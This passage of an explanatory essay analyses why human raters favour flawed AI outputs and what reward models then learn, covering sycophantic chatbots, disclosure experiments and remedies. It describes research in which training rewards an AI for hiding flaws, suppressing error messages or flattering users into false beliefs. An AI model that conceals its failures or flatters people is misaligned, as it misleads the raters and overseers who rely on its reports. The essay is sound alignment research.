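The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% power. The products in the second bracket measure how much individual choices vary, and the denominator is the square of the difference.

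With only 100 ratings per group, the power is about 30%, so about seven times out of ten the experimenter would find no statistically significant difference even though disclosure had changed one rating in ten. Such a result would not show that raters knew about the flaw and discounted it. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes that inference as treating an absence of evidence as evidence of no difference. The experiment on AI-written political paragraphs is open to the same objection.

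To support a claim that disclosure makes little difference, the experimenter needs an *equivalence test*. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends deciding in advance on the smallest difference that would matter, then testing whether the data rule out differences that large in either direction. *Combining difference and equivalence test results in spatial maps* explains that a researcher can do this by checking whether a confidence interval lies entirely inside the chosen margin. For two one-sided tests at the 5% level, this is the 90% interval.

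If the margin is 5 points, half of the raters choose the function and disclosure truly has no effect, the number needed in each group for 80% power is

$$n = \frac{(1.645+1.28)^2 \times 2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}700$$

The 1.645 comes from the 90% interval. An unlucky sample can cross the margin on either side, so each side gets half of the 20% risk of failure, which raises the earlier 0.84 to 1.28.

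An experiment with 385 ratings per group could not pass this test. If exactly half of each group chose the function, the interval would still extend almost 6 points on either side of zero. Even 1,700 ratings per group may be too few if disclosure has a small effect. If the true difference is 2 points, the chance of passing is only about 54%.

These numbers also hold only if each rating comes from a different person. If each rater judges ten pairs and choices by the same rater have a correlation of 0.2, the experimenter needs 2.8 times as many ratings, or about 1,080 per group, to detect the 10-point fall. If a fifth of the informed group ignores the message, the fall shrinks to 8 points, and detecting it takes about 600 ratings per group even with one rating per person.

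The right margin depends on what the ratings are for. A 5-point fall from 75% still leaves the function well ahead of its rival. But a fall from 52% to 47% would train a reward model to score the rival higher, so the experimenter would need a smaller margin and many more ratings.

Passing the equivalence test does not prove that raters knowingly discounted the flaw, so the experimenter still needs to ask them what they read and believed.

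### What raters' own reasons can add

Wu's experiment with swapped answers showed that people sometimes defend choices they never made, so raters' explanations alone can't establish whether they missed a flaw or knowingly discounted it. Their explanations can support other evidence, but only if the reasons concern the flaw.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, asked 500 American adults to choose between three chatbots and then give their reasons. Participants described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with each chatbot. One was sycophantic and affirmed their views, one was neutral and one challenged them. All three used the same model, GPT-4o, and participants knew them only as Models A, B and C. The sycophantic chatbot was the one that 54.6% of participants said they would most like to continue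 talking to.

The data support a narrower claim than the paper's abstract, which attributes this preference to feeling understood and not to the quality of the advice. People who picked the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than people who picked another chatbot to say that their choice understood them best. The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they cited the most useful advice. So feeling understood helps explain why people picked the sycophantic chatbot over the others, but many of them may also have valued its advice. And a non-significant difference doesn't show that usefulness mattered equally to all three groups.

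These reasons also don't show whether people knew about the flaw. Nobody had told them that one chatbot was designed to agree with them. In another of the paper's experiments, people rated a sycophantic and a neutral chatbot about equally for practical advice and new perspectives. Yet the researchers analysed advice from the different chatbots and found that the sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others. Participants may not have noticed this difference.

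They could hardly have known about the later effects either. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who talked to the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Three short conversations would not have revealed this small, delayed effect.

Feeling understood is also hard to separate from the flaw, because the agreement that can mislead people may be what makes them feel understood. Someone who says "it understood me" might want agreement, or might be just as happy with a chatbot that responded closely to what they said but disagreed.

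Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that future work should test whether people's preferences would change if they were told about a chatbot's style or warned about its consequences. Researchers would tell a random half of the participants, before they chose a model, which one had been instructed to agree with them. If a participant then picked that model and wrote "I know it takes my side, but that's what I need today", that would support knowing discounting. If they picked it and wrote "it was the most impartial", they probably hadn't believed or absorbed the disclosure.

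## Matching the remedy to the cause

A remedy for one cause can do nothing for the other. Daniel learns nothing new from a written critique, because he already knew the payment function's flaws when he chose it. A separate score for maintainability doesn't help Ruth, who never saw the copied rule and would give the function full marks. The two causes also affect training differently.

### What the reward model learns

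Under the Bradley–Terry model, an output that wins a share $p$ of its comparisons leads its rival by $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ points of reward, a quantity called the log-odds. Suppose again that 80% of raters prefer the repaired payment function to the rival, 70% prefer the flawed one when nobody mentions the flaw, and 40% prefer it after disclosure. Without disclosure, the flaw costs the function

$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} - \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} = 1.39 - 0.85 = 0.54$$

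points. The same calculation with 40% in place of 70% gives 1.79 points, more than three times as much. In the other example, where the shares are 80%, 75% and 72%, disclosure raises the cost only from 0.29 to 0.44, and the flawed function still beats its rival.

What training encourages depends on both these costs and whatever else raters like. Suppose an AI system can produce a plainer layout if it copies the rule, and that layout adds one point to its rating. With a cost of 0.54 points, copying the rule gains 0.46 points overall, so training encourages it, but with a cost of 1.79 points, copying loses 0.79. In the second example, copying gains at least 0.56 points whether or not raters know about it. Better-informed ratings would therefore fix the first system and leave the second almost unchanged.

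### Why training can reward hiding a flaw

In the first example, a quarter of raters notice the copied rule unaided. Suppose the four copies look different, with one subtracting 10% and another multiplying by 0.9, and nobody notices. The flawed function then wins 80% of its comparisons, just like the repaired one. Hiding the flaw gains the same 0.54 points as repairing it, and may be easier. The AI system doesn't have to intend this, because training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

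Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove a more general result about raters who see only part of what an AI system did. They assume that a rater estimates the value of the whole from the part she sees. Her choices then follow the Bradley–Terry model, with her estimate $\hat G$ as the score. A reward model that learns from her choices learns $\hat G$ instead of the true value $G$. Lang and colleagues compare the system that scores best on $\hat G$ with the one that scores best on $G$. If each is best only by its own measure, the system trained on her choices must do at least one of two things:

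- *Deceptive inflation* means that raters overestimate its work by more than they would overestimate the better system's, and that it scores higher as a result.
- *Overjustification* means that it keeps raters from underestimating its work, but at the expense of the work itself.

In one example of deceptive inflation, an AI system installs two programs and the rater reads only the log. If the second installation fails, the log shows an error unless the system has suppressed error messages. A rater who finds no mention of the second program has to guess whether the installation failed or the system never tried it. If she usually assumes the system never tried, a hidden failure looks better to her than a visible one, and training favours suppressing the errors.

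Overjustification comes from too much suspicion. If the log doesn't mention a successful installation, a distrustful rater may assume that the system skipped it. Training would then favour long logs that she would rather not read. Similarly, raters who suspect duplication in every function could encourage code with needlessly long explanations of where each rule is.

Ruth had all four copies on her screen, unlike the rater with the log. But the theory depends on what a rater believes, so a flaw she overlooks can have the same effect as one she can't see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reported a matching pattern, in which wrong programs became harder to read after training, but errors in the paper's training code make the cause uncertain.

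If developers know what raters believe, they can try to correct for it. In four simulated tests, ordinary training never produced the best behaviour, but a version that accounted for the rater's beliefs did in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck, because the rater's choices did not contain enough information to guarantee it. The same problem arises with the payment function if nobody notices the copied rule. The flawed and repaired versions then win equally often, and no calculation can recover the missing 1.79 points, so at least a sample of raters has to be told about the rule.

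Later theoretical work, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), develops the idea of applying a rater's feedback to the behaviour she believed she saw. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes an older method for inferring both causes from choices alone. Its program uses a person's route through a simple grid to infer whether false beliefs or a strong pull towards immediate rewards best explains their choices. Its conclusions were similar to those of human judges, but a short series of actions often fits several explanations. One comparison by a rater provides even less evidence, so these methods don't replace disclosure.

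### Helping raters see the flaw

Giving raters more time helps only if they know what to look for. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who researched each question for about 20 minutes were no more accurate than if they had accepted every AI answer. A company can test whether time is the problem by randomly giving raters either 5 or 20 minutes to review the payment function and counting how many in each group can point to the copies.

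Practice may help more. Jain and colleagues drew repeatedly on the same pool of fact-checkers, and the accuracy of those who worked without AI help rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Some of that gain could reflect who chose to come back.

Tools that suit beginners may not suit experienced raters. At first, the AI fact-checker's search results and quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right, but this benefit faded with practice. By then, the full display, which added the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, made people less accurate than they were with no help.

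Jain and colleagues also used the AI to choose which sentences people should judge. Alone, the AI judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly. When the researchers kept its confident verdicts and gave people the 280 sentences it was least confident about, accuracy rose to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when those people could see the evidence. This works only if the AI has low confidence in the cases it gets wrong. For example, an AI that confidently overlooks copied rules would never pass the payment function to a person.

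Tools that run code and search the web have also helped AI raters. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found the clearest gains on difficult programming tasks, some gains on long factual answers, and mixed results in mathematics. It did not test human raters. Running the payment function wouldn't expose the copied rule, because the function passes its tests. A suitable tool would search for duplicated code, or change the discount in one place and rerun the function.

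Written critiques can point raters to a flaw, but someone has to check them, because critics such as CriticGPT sometimes report bugs that don't exist. Companies should also make it easy to report a flaw. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked an AI's annotations of tables of emissions data. When they had to correct every annotation they marked as wrong, they made fewer corrections and left more errors in place. Some may have noticed errors and let them pass to save work, so part of what looked like poor detection could have been knowing discounting.

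Expert raters help if they can recognise the flaw. In the earlier example, only 45% of experts chose the flawed function when they weren't told about the flaw. This corresponds to a penalty of 1.59 points, close to the 1.79 points that informed novices would produce. If a flaw is so obscure that experts also miss it, their ratings would have the same problem as novices' ratings and would cost more to collect.

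### Changing the weight of a known flaw

If raters know about a flaw and accept it, a developer who disagrees can collect separate scores for qualities such as clarity and maintainability, then choose how much each counts. Separate scores should help if, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue, raters judge an answer with both strengths and weaknesses by whichever quality happens to stand out. They also warn that people interpret abstract criteria differently. "How many passages would you have to edit to change the discount?" is therefore a better question than "Is this code maintainable?"

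Separate scores move the decision about how much maintainability matters from the rater to the developer, who needs some way to justify that decision. They don't help with flaws that raters miss.

A fixed minimum standard goes further, because no amount of clarity can make up for failing it. A developer could, for example, reject any function that contains the same pricing rule more than once. Without this standard, the flawed function in the second example still scores 0.94 points higher than the other after disclosure, so a deduction of less than 0.94 points would leave it ahead. But the standard would also reject code in which the duplication is harmless.

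*Who's in Charge?* (2026) compares a standard reward model with a fixed rule in a study of *disempowerment*, in which an AI system leads people towards false beliefs, or towards judgements and actions that don't fit their own values. The researchers had one version of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, write 3,600 conversations that might invite such replies. They kept the 360 most likely to produce them and sampled 32 replies to each from another version of Claude. Choosing the replies that the reward model scored highest barely changed the rate of disempowering replies. The fixed rule chose a reply that an AI grader considered acceptable whenever there was one. Because it succeeds by design in those cases, its success doesn't show how much helpfulness a developer would lose by using it.

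### When the benefits come with the flaw

Röttger and colleagues measured such a cost in their third study of AI-written political paragraphs, where they tried to stop the AI from making writers seem more extreme than their own writing did. Each of 769 new writers gave reasons for their views on three propositions, and the AI wrote a paragraph from each set of reasons. It wrote one paragraph using the ordinary process and each of the other two using a different remedy. Another 2,543 people rated the writing without knowing who or what had produced it.

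One remedy was a 113-word instruction that described the problem and asked the AI to preserve the writer's position. It did not work reliably. On a 100-point scale, the AI made writers seem 6.2 points more extreme with the instruction and 7.4 without it. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), though a small benefit is still possible.

The other remedy, reranking, was to choose one of ten candidate paragraphs. The researchers trained one model to predict how extreme readers would find each candidate, and another to predict from the writer's reasons how extreme the writer's own paragraph would seem. They picked the candidate whose predicted score was closest to the one predicted for the writer, counting exaggeration about one and a half times as heavily as moderation because more writers had objected to it. The models' predictions were off by about 6 and 9 points on average,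 but reranking still cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, a fall of 54.6%.

The share of writers who strictly preferred the AI's paragraph to their own fell from 58.9% to 48.8%, probably because reranking also weakened effects that writers wanted. It shrank the AI's boost to clarity by 26.9%, to apparent confidence by 27.3% and to apparent knowledge by 16.7%. Readers tend to find extreme paragraphs clearer and more confident, so the less extreme paragraphs chosen by reranking were often less clear.

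Nobody told these writers which paragraphs exaggerated their views, so they had not knowingly chosen extremity. They may have liked the less extreme paragraphs less because those paragraphs were also less clear. The correlation between extremity and clarity was 0.52, so each accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. Some candidates may therefore have been both clear and moderate, but the method selected on extremity alone. Selecting for both might recover some of the lost preference. Röttger and colleagues, however, think the trade-off may be difficult to resolve fully.

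For the payment function, this means looking for a way to remove the copied rules and keep the plain layout before penalising copying in training. If the AI system can avoid copying only by writing code that raters find harder to read, they will like the new code less even though the flaw is gone.

### Asking later or asking someone else

Ratings collected after a cost has arrived can correct for both undetected flaws and knowingly discounted costs, but only if the rater recognises the cost. *Who's in Charge?* examined more than 500,000 conversations that Claude's users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users approved of potentially disempowering conversations more often than of conversations in general. Approval was well below average when the conversation showed that the user had acted or made a judgement against their own values, but above average when it showed that the user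 had adopted a false belief, probably because most of these users still held it.

The low approval is partly a result of how the researchers identified harmful actions. They looked for signs such as expressions of regret, and someone who has just written "I regretted it instantly" will seldom give a thumbs up. The data also can't show how the same person would have rated the conversation earlier. The online shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues is better evidence on that point, because the same people rated the chatbot before and after learning what they had bought.

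For code, waiting a year is rarely practical, but a developer can change the discount immediately and show raters what happens. The developer should do this for a representative range of changes, not only those that cause a failure.

Another remedy is to collect ratings from the people the flaw will affect. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers of open-source software would have rejected about half of the AI-written code they reviewed, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their decisions. All of that code had passed the tests in a well-known programming benchmark. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* describes the sample as 296 contributions to three projects, reviewed by four maintainers.

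The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their work, so the share may differ for current systems. The maintainers may have been strict because they would have had to look after the code, or because they knew it far better than an ordinary rater would, and the result can't distinguish between these explanations. Separating stakes from expertise would require comparing equally skilled programmers, only some of whom have to maintain the code.

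Maintainers also accept a lot of flawed code. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), maintainers accepted 73.5% of the changes in which agents reorganised existing code. Many of the accepted changes introduced new code-quality warnings, although these often removed old warnings too. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) studied AI-written changes that drew no comments and found that the accepted and rejected ones had very similar effects on complexity, quality problems and security weaknesses. Evidently, people who have to live with a flaw don't always notice it or reject it.

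When maintainers do object, it may be because an AI wrote the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept changes without asking for an explanation, if the changes had passed automatic checks. For changes that reorganise code, 146 reviewers were less willing if an AI had written them and 21 were more willing. The study found no evidence that this reluctance depended on reviewing experience. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers closed most of the AI contributions in its sample without comment, and closed some only because the code looked AI-written. A company that wants maintainers to judge the copied rule should therefore not tell them whether a person or an AI wrote the function, and should point out the rule to a random half of them.

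### Whether to override an informed preference

Daniel may have good reasons for his choice. If the plain layout saves more time than the copied rule is likely to waste, a developer who penalises the rule makes the product worse. Raters also know things about their own needs that a developer doesn't. If developers can dismiss any informed choice by saying the rater gave a flaw too little weight, they can use ratings to confirm whatever they already believe.

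Some people accept flaws that others find objectionable. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative patterns in chatbots, found that some participants recognised flattery as manipulation and didn't mind it. They described it as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Others were angry, and some felt that users could do little about it. Such resignation can look like acceptance, so a researcher should check that raters had a reasonable alternative before treating their choice as a real preference.

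The argument for overriding a preference is strongest when someone else bears the consequences. The customer who receives 180 euros instead of 190 had no say in Daniel's choice. The readers of AI-assisted paragraphs in Röttger and colleagues' study may be another example. In a game, readers could give part of a 20-pence stake to a paragraph's writer, who they believed might return some of it with a gain. They gave 2.49 pence more for the AI-assisted paragraph than for the writer's own when AI had greatly changed their impressions of the writer, but only 0.58 pence more when it had changed them little. Heavily changed paragraphs were also more persuasive. Neither result proves harm, since the extra trust may have been deserved, but writers who accept the distortion make a choice that affects other people.

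Ordinary reward training is poorly suited to such cases. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when raters differ in ways the reward model's inputs don't capture, the model ranks outputs by their average share of wins against the alternatives, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that training then shifts the AI system towards outputs with higher Borda scores. The rule counts how many people prefer an output, but not how much they gain or lose. If a function saves 80% of its users one hour and wastes ten hours for each of the other 20%, it wins 80% of comparisons even though users lose 1.2 hours on average.

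Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users are well off and prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, so training removes information that a minority badly needs. Nobody in the example missed a flaw. Their analysis suggests asking people how much each output is worth to them, because a model fitted to those amounts in the standard way learns the average value. That works only if the people harmed are among the raters. The shop's customers never rate code, so someone has to estimate their losses.

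A developer can then deduct those losses from the reward. Suppose offering raters one euro to take an output raises its score by half a point. If the copied rule is expected to cost other people three euros, the developer would deduct 1.5 points, and the flawed function in the second example would go from 0.94 points ahead of its rival to 0.56 behind. The deduction should be smaller if informed raters already took those people's losses into account.

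Overriding a preference for the sake of the rater's later self is harder to justify. Regret alone doesn't show that an informed choice was a mistake. *Who's in Charge?* describes people who sent AI-written messages to partners or relatives and soon wished they had trusted their own instincts, but nobody had warned them beforehand, so they may simply have lacked information. Regret can also follow a sensible risk that turned out badly. A stronger case needs evidence that informed raters who accept a downside for themselves lose more than they gain on average. Without such evidence, the developer should leave the preference alone when the downside affects only the rater.

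### Choosing a remedy

Many experiments will find both causes. Suppose 90% of raters prefer the repaired version to the rival, while 85% prefer the flawed version to the rival before the flaw is disclosed and 65% do afterwards. Only a fifth of raters notice the flaw unaided, and disclosure would change 20 choices in every 100, yet most informed raters still accept the flaw. The developer should begin with informed ratings, because it is easier to judge how much a flaw matters to people once they know about it.

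| Result | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The flawed output loses after disclosure, and few raters notice the flaw unaided (80%, 70%, 40%) | Undetected flaw | Give raters evidence or checked critiques, or hire experts who can spot the flaw |
| Disclosure changes little, although raters understood and believed it (80%, 75%, 72%) | Knowing discounting | Leave the preference alone if only the raters pay. If others pay, deduct their losses or set a minimum standard |
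| Disclosure changes many choices, but the flawed output still wins (90%, 85%, 65%) | Both | Train on informed ratings, then treat the remaining preference as knowing discounting |
| Informed novices accept the flaw and informed experts reject it | Novices may underestimate the cost, or experts may have different tastes or stakes | Give both groups a written cost estimate and test again |
| A cost estimate changes little, but a demonstration changes a lot | Raters may fail to imagine the cost, or the demonstration may make it seem certain | Show failures as often as they really occur, then collect new ratings |
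| Informed raters accept the flaw only when the repair removes something they like | The flaw comes with a benefit | Look for outputs that have the benefit without the flaw, and score both qualities |
| Disclosure changes little, but many raters misunderstood or doubted it | Unknown | Rewrite the disclosure and test again |
| A general warning changes little | Unknown | Test a specific disclosure before choosing a remedy |
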